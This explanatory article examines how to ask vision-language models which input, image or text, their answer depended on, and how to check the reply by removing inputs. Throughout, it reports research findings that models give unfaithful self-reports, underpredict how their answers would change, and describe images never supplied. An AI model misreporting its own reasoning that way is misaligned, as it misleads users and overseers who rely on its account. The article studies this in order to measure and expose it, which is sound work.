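# Asking Multimodal Models Which Input They Used, and Checking the Answer

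## What it means to ask a model which input it used

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers call each kind of input, such as text, image, audio or video, a modality. After a VLM answers a question about an image and a text together, a user can ask which of the two it based its answer on. The reply is a modality self-report, and like any other output, it may be true or false. Unlike most of what a model writes about itself, it is fairly simple to check by removing one input, running the model again and comparing the answers.

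The example used throughout is a model that receives a film's plot summary and poster and must name the film's genres from a fixed list of 23. Suppose the summary tells of two sisters who reopen their late father's hotel, and the poster shows a bloodied hand against a window. The model answers "Drama, Horror". Which input determined that answer? This film is invented, but *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) gave ten VLMs the same task, using 300 films from mm-IMDb, a public dataset of posters, plot summaries and genre labels.

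A mistake about a film's genre does little harm. A clinician who gives a VLM a chest X-ray and a written report has more reason to ask which one it used, because the two can disagree. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, produced such disagreements on purpose. They asked eight VLMs to sort 1,000 chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, each with its report attached. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 got 83% right. When the researchers kept the X-ray but substituted a report from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18%. When they kept the report but substituted the X-ray, still scoring against the original diagnosis, accuracy was 82%. GPT-5 was in effect reading the report. This is somewhat reasonable, since a radiology report usually names the finding, and the report alone was enough for 83%. But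 a doctor who wants a second reading of the scan then gets the first reading back, and can't tell this from a yes-or-no answer. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word, each of which the network represents as a list of numbers. A multimodal model turns images into tokens too. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, divides a picture into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, pools these 4,096 patches into 256 tokens and places them in the same sequence as the words (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Gemma 4, one of the model families in the film study, caps an image at 70 to 1,120 tokens, depending on the setting, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Its 12-billion-parameter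 version has no separate image encoder and projects raw patches of pixels straight into the language model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that converts an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 codes from a fixed visual vocabulary, which is added to the vocabulary of words.

From that point one network processes everything. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a single stream of tokens, some of them visual, from which the model predicts the next text token. Each layer updates the numbers at a position with information from other positions. By the last layer, the numbers that yield the word "Horror" may combine information about the bloodied hand, the dead father and much that the network learned in training. This design does not record which tokens determined the output. When the user asks which input decided the genres, the model answers by predicting more text, as it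 did to produce the genres, and it may have no separate record of the input used to draw on.

VLMs do keep track of a related fact, which is where a piece of content came from. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) paired photographs with captions that described something else, and asked 11 VLMs what was in the image or what was in the caption. The larger models, such as Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B, nearly always reported from the input the question named, though several smaller ones did so unreliably. In the three models that the researchers examined more closely, a simple linear classifier could tell image tokens from caption tokens without error, even before the language model had processed either. So a model may well be able to state that the hand was on the poster, but this doesn't show whether "Horror" would have been in the answer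 without it.

### Three meanings of "used"

The question "which input did you use?" is ambiguous, and its possible meanings call for different evidence.

Asking a model which input it used can mean asking where the relevant evidence lies. A person can answer this from the inputs and the task, without running any model. In the film case, the blood is on the poster and the bereavement is in the summary. GoldenView, a set of driving questions with images from six car-mounted cameras, is annotated with the camera view that supports the answer.

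The question can also be about dependence, meaning whether the answer would have been different without the input. Modality ablation tests this by removing one input, running the model again and comparing this single-input answer with the joint answer, which the model gave when it had both inputs. If the model still answers "Drama, Horror" without the poster, the answer did not depend on the poster in this sense, even if the poster suggests horror.

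A model's answer may not depend on the input that contains the evidence for it. The evidence for a finding on a chest X-ray is in the X-ray, yet Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found that LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM, answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question it answered, whichever image it received. In the same study, a language model that never received an image scored 91.8% on a block of 452 questions, ahead of a VLM that did have the radiographs. The finding was present in every question in that block, so "yes" was always right. The driving questions are a less lopsided test, and they gave a similar result. Javadov and colleagues split the six cameras into two sets of three, so that only one set included the annotated view. In 305 of 504 pairings of a model with a question, each set alone led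 to the same answer that the model gave with all six views. Some of these matches will be lucky guesses, because the questions are multiple choice. Even so, the annotation is not a reliable guide to which view a model's answer depends on.

A model's answer may also come from neither input. Javadov and colleagues also gave the eight open-weight models only the title of each film. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B reached 93% of its score with plot and poster together, and Gemma 4 E2B kept the smallest share, 60%. Knowledge of films from training helps a model name genres, and a question that offers only "the plot" and "the poster" as replies omits that source.

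Finally, the question can be about what happened inside the network. In Gemma 3 4B, Yang and colleagues replaced parts of each layer with trained stand-ins that break the layer's activity into nameable features, then traced which features fed which others on the way to the output. In the early layers, most features responded to either image or text. Features that combined visual and verbal content appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. In one case, the model miscounted the fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand. Strong features for "hand" in general activated those for "five" and outweighed the visual evidence for six. The model clearly processed the image but still got it wrong, which comparing answers could not have shown. However, interpreting the features for one prompt took about 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor, experts had to group them by hand, and the work covers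 a single small model.

Ablation tests dependence, not the other two meanings. The difference between dependence and internal processing matters most when two inputs support the same answer. If the summary also mentions a ghost in the cellar, the poster and the summary may both push the network towards "Horror", with either one sufficient. The answer then stays the same when either input is removed. An account of the computation would include both inputs, but ablation would show only that the answer didn't depend on either one in particular. Javadov and colleagues therefore make no claim about internal computation. They also acknowledge an objection by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who argue that tests on outputs alone can show whether a model is consistent with itself, but not whether an explanation is faithful to the reasoning behind an answer. The narrower result may be enough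 for the clinician, who wants to know whether the diagnosis would stay the same without the report, but it is not enough for a researcher who wants to know how the model reaches its diagnoses.

### Reports about inputs present and inputs missing

A self-report can be retrospective or prospective. In a retrospective report, the model states what role each input played in an answer it gave when it had both. For the film, it might state that the plot summary alone would have led to "Drama, Horror" and the poster alone to "Horror", which means it claims the summary was enough. Such claims fall into four categories: text only, image only, both needed, or either suffices. Running the model on the summary alone checks the claim about the summary. If the result is just "Drama", the report overstated the summary's role.

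In a prospective report, the model has only one of the inputs and predicts how its answer would change if it received the other. For example, given the summary without the poster, the model answers "Drama". Asked what it would answer with the poster, it repeats "Drama" and adds a sufficiency claim, that the summary is enough to determine the answer. The experimenter then supplies the poster. If the answer becomes "Drama, Horror", both the prediction and the sufficiency claim were wrong.

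The prospective report is more useful when an input is missing in practice, because a camera has failed or a scan has not arrived. A person reading the output would want a warning that the missing input could change it. If the model falsely claims that the inputs it has are sufficient, the reader gets no such warning, which Javadov and colleagues call a silent sufficiency failure.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

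In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew a distinction that most later work relies on. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reasoned. They warned that confusing the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Readers' approval therefore cannot be the test of a model's self-report. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute an explanation, because otherwise nearly anything would pass for one.

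Javadov and colleagues use behavioural faithfulness, which an experiment can score. It is the agreement between what a model states about its dependence on its inputs and how it behaves when someone removes or restores them. A model's report can be faithful in this sense even if the network did not reason in the way the report describes, or if the model's answer is wrong.

Suppose mm-IMDb lists the hotel film as a comedy, but the model answered "Drama, Horror" and reported that the summary alone would have given "Drama" and the poster alone "Horror". If the experimenter runs the model on each input separately and gets exactly those answers, the report is faithful even though the genres are wrong. Now suppose the film really is a horror drama, and the model explains that it included "Horror" because of the bloodied hand on the poster. If the summary alone also yields "Drama, Horror", the poster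 made no difference to the answer, so the report is unfaithful even though the genres are right and the explanation is plausible. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same point about vision-language tasks generally, noting that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still misdescribe how the model reached its conclusion.

Someone who relies on judgement alone sees no reason to check further when a model gives a right answer and a sensible explanation. But when researchers did check, the models' reports of which input they used were often wrong.

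### Redundant, unique and complementary inputs

The content of a good report depends on how the two inputs relate. Inputs are redundant when they carry the same information, as a function's formula and its graph do. An input is unique when it alone contains what the question asks for, such as the front camera's view of a pedestrian whom the rear cameras cannot see. Inputs are complementary when the full answer requires both. The hotel film is an example if "Drama" comes only from the summary and "Horror" only from the poster. Some other films in the dataset can be classified by genre from the plot alone and others from the poster alone, so Javadov and colleagues class the film task as mixed.

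Information theory gives these relations a more exact form. Write X₁ for the plot summary, X₂ for the poster and Y for the genres, and let I stand for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells about another. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) splits what the two inputs jointly tell about Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

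R is redundancy, the information common to both inputs. U₁ is the information found only in the summary, and U₂ is the information found only in the poster. S is synergy, the information available only from the two together. The summary alone provides R + U₁, the poster alone provides R + U₂, and the pair provides R + U₁ + U₂ + S. Measuring these three totals gives three equations with four unknowns, so a further definition is needed to determine the parts.

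Complementary inputs can involve uniqueness or synergy. If the summary shows whether a film is a drama, the poster shows whether it is a horror film, and the two answers are independent, each input contributes one unique bit and synergy is zero. Sarcasm, an example from *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024), involves synergy because the meaning comes from the clash between friendly words and an unfriendly face. Ablation cannot tell these two cases apart, because in both, neither input alone reproduces the joint answer.

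All of this describes the data, but a model may not be able to use everything the data contain. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) instead defines the same categories through predictions. For instance, inputs are redundant to the extent that each alone and both together lead to similar predictions, which is close to what ablation measures. The two kinds of definition can disagree. Javadov and colleagues gave their models mathematical problems in which text and picture were equivalent by construction. The models did better from the text in 19 of 20 comparisons, by a median of 13.7 percentage points when classifying functions as even, odd or neither, and 31.6 points when computing the maximum flow through a network. If a model cannot read the graph, its report that "the graph would have done as well as the formula" is wrong about its own answer, even though it is right about the mathematics.

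## How to word and place the question

"Which input did you use?" is too ambiguous to ask a model. An experimenter who plans to check the reply by ablation needs to ask whether the answer would change without a particular input, which a second run of the model can confirm or refute. The exact wording also matters. In one test, deleting a single clause from the prompt roughly tripled how often two models predicted that their answer would change if a film poster or plot summary were missing.

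### Four answer formats

For the hotel film, the model answered "Drama, Horror". The experimenter could request a label by asking, "Did your answer rest on the plot, the poster, both or either?" Labels are easy to count, but "both" is ambiguous. It can mean that the answer needed both inputs, or only that the model looked at both. The experimenter can remove the ambiguity by spelling out the option ("both needed: neither input alone would have led to this answer"), and can then test the label by running the model on each input alone. This test is loose, because any two single-input answers other than "Drama, Horror" will confirm "both needed", whether the plot alone leads to "Drama" or to "Western".

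A percentage split ("How much of your answer came from the plot, and how much from the poster?") is harder to check, although it looks more precise. Removing the poster either changes the genres or leaves them alone, so the result can't be compared directly with a figure like 70%. An even split is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the answer needed both inputs or that either one was enough. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank compute shares using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. But a model that writes "70%" hasn't done that calculation, and the question doesn't specify it.

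People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement the interviewer offers, and yes/no questions to models, such as "Did you use the poster?", have the same problem. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested language models for this tendency in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They took 176 two-option opinion questions from Pew Research surveys, such as whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the pandemic, and rewrote each as an invitation to agree with the first option. They drew 50 answers to each version from nine models. The rewording significantly shifted the answers of seven models. Six moved towards agreement, by up to 18.5 points, and Llama 2 13B moved 11.9 points away from it.

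Those models are old, and opinion questions have no right answer, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a current VLM reporting on its own behaviour. But Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found more recent evidence of the same weakness. Recasting questions in a yes/no format significantly changed models' answers across tasks, in English, German and Polish. Yes/no questions also reward a model for always giving the same answer. If it always says "yes", as LLaVA-Med-7B did with chest X-rays, its report is correct whenever the input did matter.

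Javadov and colleagues chose a fourth format, the named counterfactual. They asked the model which genres it would give from the plot summary alone, and which from the poster alone. Each reply is an answer to the original task, so the experimenter can check it by running the model on that input alone and comparing the two lists of genres, without interpreting an explanation or deciding what "used" meant. The experimenter can also label the self-report "text only" if only the plot-alone list matches the joint answer, or "both needed" if neither list does.

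A match is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. The answer to a maximum-flow problem can be any integer in a wide range, so a lucky match is very unlikely. When the task is to classify a function as even, odd or neither, a model with no knowledge of its own behaviour would still match about a third of the time. The format also requires one specific change to the inputs. Javadov and colleagues did not ask for a report when they gave models only a film's title, because adding the plot and adding the poster are different counterfactuals that may have different answers.

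A structured reply is only useful if software can read it. Javadov and colleagues asked for each item on its own labelled line, and 3.0% of the completed self-report responses lacked at least one readable item. The rate varied widely. When Qwen3.5 35B-A3B worked on maximum-flow problems from the text alone, 71.3% of its completed responses had no readable sufficiency claim. In the failed responses the researchers inspected, the model had written "SUFFICIENT" or "INSUFFICIENT" on its own line without the required label. A more tolerant parser would have recovered these claims.

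### Describing an input is not using it

A model can accurately describe the bloodied hand on a film poster, and readers may then assume that the hand is why it answered "Horror". To prevent this, Javadov and colleagues included in their film and mathematics prompts the warning that "describing an input is not the same as using it". They told the models to credit an input only if the answer would have been different without it. They left out any general appeal to be honest or accurate, so that the report would rest on this specific commitment. Katie Matton and colleagues had earlier used a second model to judge whether an explanation implied that something influenced the answer or merely mentioned it. When the distinction is in the prompt, the model being tested has to make that judgement itself.

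The criterion works badly when either input alone would have led to the same answer. A model that follows the instruction should then credit neither, and its explanation may read as if neither input led to the genres. The named counterfactuals avoid this problem because both lists match the joint answer, which shows the experimenter that either input was enough. It is therefore better to score the named answers and treat the surrounding prose as commentary.

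The same prompts explicitly allow the model to call an input irrelevant, describing this as "a normal and useful outcome". Without that permission, a request to assess each input implies that each one contributed something, and a model that dismisses the poster may appear to be refusing the task. Javadov and colleagues had a specific reason to worry about images, because Parcalabescu and Frank had found that images contribute more to models' explanations than to their answers. A model might therefore mention the poster in its explanation even if the poster had little effect on the genres.

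But the permission might also push models too far the other way. On films, they claimed more often than was true that the plot alone had been enough, and a prompt that presents an irrelevant input as a useful finding could encourage such claims. No one has measured this effect, because the experiment with alternative wordings, described below, covered only prompts with one input missing. The driving results can't settle the question either, because they differ from the others in both task and wording. Javadov and colleagues state that every prompt with both inputs contains the warning and the permission, but the driving prompt they print contains neither. The only related text in it is a statement that one, both or neither of the answers from a single set of cameras may match the combined answer.

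The prompt must also leave out facts that could suggest an answer. For example, the prompts for the mathematical problems never mention that the text and the picture are equivalent. If they did, the model could report that either input would do without any information about how well it reads graphs.

### Asking about a missing input

For a prospective report from the plot summary alone, the named counterfactual is the list of genres the model would give with the poster added. Javadov and colleagues told the models not to discuss whether more input would be welcome, because that question is easy to answer and the answer is impossible to grade. They also asked the models to choose between two statements: that the plot settles the genres and the poster would not change the answer, or that the plot does not settle them and the poster would. Neither statement contains the word "yes". Comparing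 the model's choice with the genres it named shows whether its two replies agree.

Survey designers would object that each statement contains two claims. The summary might be too vague for a model to settle the genres, and the model might also predict that a plain portrait of the lead actor would add nothing. Neither statement would then be true, so the experimenter would learn less from the model's choice than the wording suggests. It would be cleaner to ask only whether the missing input would change the answer, and ablation can test that claim directly.

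The way the prompt introduced the named genres is another problem. The model was instructed to repeat its genres unchanged if the poster would not alter them, with the note that "that is the expected answer whenever the poster image would add nothing". A model may repeat its answer because it predicts that the poster would change nothing, or because it is following this hint. To find out which, Javadov and colleagues tried four other wordings on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the largest dense model in each open-weight family. The table gives the share of items on which the models predicted a changed answer, as the median of four cases (two models, each with two choices of missing input).

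| Wording | Films | Driving questions |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with the hint | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| Hint removed, nothing else changed | 32.0% | 6.7% |
| Hint removed, questions reworded and reordered | 20.9% | 14.8% |
| A new answer and a repeated one called equally expected | 17.6% | 13.0% |
| Default, with "insufficient" listed first | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| *Answers that did change once the input was restored* | *68.8%* | *25.7%* |

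The hint lowered the film predictions, but even without it the median prediction was less than half the actual rate of change. A balanced mention of repetition also led to lower predictions than no mention. On the mathematical problems, the median prediction was 0% under every wording, but restoring the missing input changed a median of 5.9% of answers about functions and 12.9% of answers about maximum flow.

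The four alternative wordings, two models, four tasks and two choices of missing input make 64 combinations. Actual change exceeded predicted change in 52 of them, equalled it in eight and fell short in four. Rewording the prompt usually doesn't eliminate the underprediction, but the size of the gap depends partly on the prompt. In one film case, rewording and reordering the prompt raised predicted change to 69.8%, above the actual 62.9%. The predictions could still be poor, since a model could predict change at the right rate but for the wrong films.

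The experiment tested only a small number of models, and it has two other limits. Javadov and colleagues reran only the reports, and compared every wording with the rate of actual change measured under the default wording. A new wording may also alter the answer the model gives before its prediction, so a stricter test would measure actual change separately for each wording. The reworded and reordered prompt also changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell which of them affected the predictions.

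Listing "insufficient" first made little difference to the predictions, but this is weak evidence against an order effect. The researchers reversed the two sufficiency statements and reported the effect on the named answers, which the model does not pick from those statements. They did not report the effect on the model's choice between the statements, where an order effect would be most likely. Tjuatja and colleagues found that order effects vary greatly between models. Reversing the options in 271 survey questions moved Llama 2 13B's answers by an average of 45.8 points but had no significant effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo's. An experimenter can guard against order effects by listing each statement first on half of the items.

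Tjuatja and colleagues also gave their models questions with typing errors and scrambled letters, which make no difference to people's answers. All nine models changed their answers significantly for at least some of these. Any one wording is therefore unlikely to be neutral, and a measured rate of predicted change means little without the prompt that produced it. Testing several wordings and reporting the range of results is more informative than defending a single wording.

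### What asking does to the answer

Asking for a report can change the answer it is supposed to explain. Javadov and colleagues ran every condition twice, once asking only for the answer and once asking for the answer and a report in the same response. Across 96 combinations of open-weight model, task and inputs, adding the report lowered task performance by a median of 3.6 percentage points. The loss was statistically clear in 39 combinations, and none showed a clear gain. The median loss was largest, at 18.4 points, on maximum-flow problems with both inputs. Gemma 4 E4B fell from 85.9% to 37.5% on these problems, although 99% of its responses were readable.

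The researchers suggest that producing an answer and a structured report together overloads the smaller models. This fits the maximum-flow results but not the film results. With plot and poster together, GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the two proprietary models, lost 8.7 points when it also had to report, more than any open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 5.5. Asking for a report sometimes helped. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 39.1% of maximum-flow problems from the drawing alone under the plain prompt, and 62.5% when it also had to report. The request for an assessment may have led it to write out more of its working, which the plain prompt did not encourage.

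Asking a model to report which input it used can change many of its answers while leaving its average score about the same. When the open-weight models had only one of the two film inputs, the request changed the answer on a median 59.8% of items. That figure is high partly because adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change, as from "Drama, Horror" to "Drama, Horror, Mystery". For classifying functions from one input, the corresponding figure was 4.2%. On driving questions with all six cameras, the median score rose by 1.8 points, but 11.8% of answers changed.

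Some answers change between runs of the same prompt because the serving software's arithmetic varies slightly. The researchers repeated one film condition three times with Gemma 4 E2B, and one or two of 41 answers changed each time. This check was small and covered only one model, but it suggests that this variation accounts for little of the 59.8%.

This matters to anyone who wants to understand answers a system has already given. Suppose a film archive has used a VLM to label its catalogue and now wants to know which labels were based on the posters. If it runs the model again and asks for reports, many labels will change, and the reports for those films will be about the new labels instead of the ones in the catalogue. The archive could discard every film whose label changed, but that may be more than half of them, and the rest would probably over-represent the easy films.

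### In the same response or a follow-up turn

Javadov and colleagues accept the disturbance to keep each report tied to a particular answer. They argue that in a follow-up turn, the model would be responding to its earlier answer and a new instruction, and nothing would require its report to match that answer, so it might describe an answer it never gave. Asking for both in one response ensures that the report and the answer come from the same run.

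A follow-up question can also link the report to the answer if the first answer remains in the conversation. The single-response prompt relies on the model choosing its answer before assessing it, but does not guarantee that order. It tells the model to commit to an answer, assess it in prose and finish with three labelled lines, the first of which contains the answer. In the main experiment, the models ran without a separate reasoning phase, and nothing forced them to write the genres before the assessment. A model could therefore discuss the poster at length and then choose genres to suit the discussion. The report would then have helped to produce the answer, which may be one reason why so many film answers changed. Requiring the answer line first would remove this possibility with almost no extra effort.

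Asking in a follow-up turn doesn't change the original answer. The model names the genres under the plain prompt, and the experimenter then asks which genres it would have given from the plot alone. The experimenter can compare this report with single-input runs that used the same plain prompt, so a difference between prompts can't be mistaken for a false report. Of the two methods, only a follow-up lets the film archive ask about the labels already in the catalogue.

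The drawback is that the model can infer its report from the transcript. It can see the summary, the poster and the answer "Drama, Horror", and write a plausible connection between them, as any other reader could. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options. The conversation recorded no choice, so there was none to retrieve. Once a model had named an option, its later explanations followed that choice. When the researchers instead wrote a secret choice and a reason for it into the conversation beforehand, the models' explanations gave that reason. The comparison with modality reports is imperfect, because the film answer either did or did not depend on the poster. But the experiment shows that an explanation can fit an earlier choice without revealing what caused it.

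A model may also be more inclined to defend an answer it can see. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had given it. When the researchers replaced the displayed answer with a wrong one, the models changed it significantly more often, so they were not simply copying it. The experiment tested how models change their answers, not how they report which inputs they used, but the same bias could lead a model to overstate how firmly the plot determines the genres.

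Asking in a single response does not avoid these problems. A model writes its response in sequence, so when it names the genres for the plot alone, its joint answer is already in the context. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) examines systems that retrieve documents and cite them while writing an answer. It finds that these citations can be rationalizations, attached to claims the model would have made anyway.

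No published experiment appears to compare the two placements for modality reports. The closest is a text-only study by Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Ten models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then made a minimal edit meant to reverse its own classification, and the researchers tested the edit by having the model classify the new text. They requested the edit either in the same dialogue as the original classification or in a new one that merely stated the label.

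Asking for the edit in the same dialogue as the classification raised the success rate in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and task, typically by a few percentage points. So the earlier exchange seems to help a model predict its own behaviour, although it contains both the original instructions and the answer, and either could be responsible. Both versions requested the edit after the classification, so the study did not directly test asking for both at once.

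Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to list the words that had caused its classification before it edited the text. In 15 of the 20 combinations, these edits were the best match for the evidence marked by human annotators. But compared with edits from the fresh dialogue without a list, they reversed the classification more often in 11 combinations and less often in nine. Asking for reasons before the counterfactual, as the film prompt does, may therefore make a report look more sensible without making it more accurate.

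*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a manipulation that could show how much a follow-up report depends on the transcript. Fifteen models each chose between two responses, then received a calmly worded message saying they had preferred the one they rejected. In a control condition, the message described the choice correctly. For the hotel film, an experimenter could replace "Drama, Horror" in the transcript with "Comedy" and then ask which genres the model would have given from the plot alone. If the model now names "Comedy", its report depends on the displayed answer.

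Comparing the two placements would take few extra runs. The experimenter could ask one copy of the model for an answer and a report together, with the answer line first, and ask another copy the follow-up question after it has answered the plain prompt. In both reports, the model names the genres it would give from the plot alone and from the poster alone, so the experimenter can grade both against the same two single-input runs.

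## Finding out what the answer depended on by removing an input

An ablation with two inputs takes four runs, in which the model answers with both inputs, with each one alone, and with neither. For the hotel film, the model names the genres from the summary and poster together, from the summary alone, from the poster alone, and from a prompt with only the list of 23 genres and the request to choose. All four runs should ask only for the answer, because asking for a self-report changes many answers. Each further input doubles the number of runs, so a system that takes text, video and sound needs eight.

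The first three runs show which inputs reproduce the joint answer, and that is enough to sort it into one of the four categories, from "text only" to "either suffices". They can't show whether the model needed any input at all. Suppose the model answers "Drama" in all three runs. That pattern counts as "either suffices", meaning that the summary or the poster alone was enough. But "Drama" applies to 152 of the 300 films in the sample, so it is also a good guess for a model that knows nothing about the film. If the model still answers "Drama" in the fourth run, where it gets neither the summary nor the poster, it didn't need either one.

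In the film study, the closest thing to a fourth run is one in which Javadov and colleagues supplied only the title. Models achieved 60% to 93% of their joint score this way. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, at the top of that range, scored 61.7 out of 100 from the title, 63.4 from the plot and 56.6 from the poster. The comparison is rough because the title run counts each film once, while the others count it once for every plot summary in the dataset. When a model like this gives the same genres from the plot and from the poster, each input may have done little more than identify the film.

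Still, a title is itself an input, and one like "2001: A Space Odyssey" hints at the genre even to someone who has never heard of the film. The researchers also scored the title-only answers against the dataset's labels but did not report how often they matched the model's own joint answer, so the results don't show which "either suffices" cases the title would explain. To find out, an experimenter would need to run the model with the title alone, to catch films it recognizes, and with only the list of genres, to catch its default guess.

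The driving questions were not run without cameras. This omission matters more for them because either half of the cameras so often led to the joint answer. One question asks what visible constraints make moving to the right more feasible than driving straight on. Only the correct option of the four mentions a way past on the right, so a careful reader can pick it without a picture. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 85.5% with one half of the cameras and 90.9% with the other, although the first half contained the annotated view for only 25 of the 55 questions and the second for 27. A model that needed that view, and guessed whenever it was missing, would have scored about 60% with either half. Perhaps the other cameras showed enough, or perhaps the wording was enough to identify the answer. A run with the question alone would help distinguish these explanations.

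### Removing an image without mentioning it

A run without the image is a fair test only if nothing else about the task changes. The prompt can spoil the test if it still refers to an image or mentions that there isn't one.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed how readily models accept a reference to a missing image. They wrote Phantom-0, a benchmark of 200 questions about images from 20 categories, and sent the questions without any images. They counted a response as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt or noting that the image was missing. Every model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions typical of evaluations, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical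 image, 200 times each, without providing any images. Heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma were among the most common diagnoses.

Removing a film's poster may have the same effect if the prompt still says that it includes both a plot summary and a poster. The model may imagine a poster and choose genres to suit it. The experimenter would then be measuring its answer to the plot and an imaginary poster, which may differ from its answer to the plot alone.

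Telling the model that an input is missing causes a different problem. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without their images. One version of the prompt didn't mention the missing image, while the other acknowledged that it was missing and told the model to guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt asked for a guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model scored higher with the first version in 23 subjects and with the second in five.

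The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if the image were there. They base this on a single model's scores, and the second prompt both reported the missing image and asked for a guess. A prompt that only reported the missing image would show which change mattered. Either way, announcing the missing image in an ablation can lower accuracy by itself, and the experimenter will then attribute the whole loss to the missing image.

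Models often lose surprisingly little accuracy when images are silently removed. Across four models and six benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues found that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without images. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with medical ones towards the top. These ratios include lucky guesses, so they overstate how well the models can do without images. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions about medical scans, and a model that scored 70% with the scans could keep 71% of that score by tossing a coin. Luck does not explain all of the remaining accuracy, though. The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored the average radiologist and every frontier model they compared it with, so the wording of those questions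 must reveal a good deal about the answers.

In the film and mathematics runs, Javadov and colleagues removed the missing input from both the message and the task description. A model that receives only the plot summary, with no request for a self-report, therefore gets a prompt that never mentions posters. In the driving runs, however, whenever the researchers withheld three cameras, they listed them in the prompt and stated that their images were not supplied. The driving answers may therefore reflect some of the caution that comes from telling a model that inputs are missing, and are not directly comparable with the film answers.

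Many practical questions, such as "Is there a fracture in this X-ray?", have to mention the image. It is probably best to leave the question unchanged, remove the X-ray without telling the model, and count replies that mention the missing image as a separate outcome. Counting them as changed answers would make a model appear to depend on images simply because it detected that one was missing.

### Blank, damaged and swapped inputs

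An experimenter can also replace an input with something uninformative instead of deleting it. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) used 658 short clips in which a visible object makes a sound, such as a ringing church bell. They asked models to choose the class that best described either the picture or the sound. They then turned every frame black, kept the soundtrack, and asked what the video showed. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that takes video, sound and text, chose the right class for 76.7% of the clips when it had the picture. It still did so for 45.3% with black frames, where it could infer a bell, for example, from the ringing.

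In the reverse test, which silenced the soundtrack, the same model named the sound correctly in 54.4% of clips, compared with 46.6% with the sound on. (The paper's text gives 46.6% as the score for silent clips, but its table lists it as the score with sound.) The models in these tests generally used whatever input was left instead of declining to answer. High accuracy with a blank input is therefore evidence that another input can substitute for it, but it doesn't show whether the model detected that anything was wrong.

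A blank is also an input. A model might mistake a black rectangle for a horror film's poster and so add "Horror". Blanks may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. PandaGPT, an older model in the same test, stopped producing coherent output when the frames were replaced with black ones, which reveals little about how it uses normal video. Deleting the input avoids both problems if the model can run without it, because a plot summary without a poster is ordinary text.

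Damaging part of an input can show which part mattered. For the hotel film, an experimenter could paint over the title on the poster and leave the artwork intact. If the model then gave different genres, it was probably recognizing the film by name or taking a hint from the title. Javadov and colleagues removed only whole inputs and left partial damage to future work.

Swapping an input for one from another item keeps the format familiar, since the model still receives a real poster, but it adds false information. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) applies this test to 255 questions, each about an object or event, such as a barking dog, that a video, a recording and a text all present. People could identify it from any one of the three between 93% and 95% of the time, so no input was much easier to recognize than another. The researchers replaced the inputs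 with those of other objects in all eight combinations, which is the set of runs that Shapley values require. Replacing only the text lowered the ten models' scores by an average of 19.5 points. Replacing only the video lowered them by 6.1 points, and replacing only the sound barely lowered them.

This doesn't mean that the models needed the text. If the researchers had deleted it, the dog would still have been visible and audible, and accuracy might hardly have changed. A text about thunder not only leaves out the dog but also suggests another answer. Chen and colleagues found that contradicting an input can lower accuracy more than removing it. Black frames cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the visual question to 45.3%, while a short false caption cut it to 37.8% with the video intact. The same caution applies to the chest X-ray experiment by Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues. Swapping in another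 patient's report showed that GPT-5 followed the report over the scan, but not how well it would have read the scan alone.

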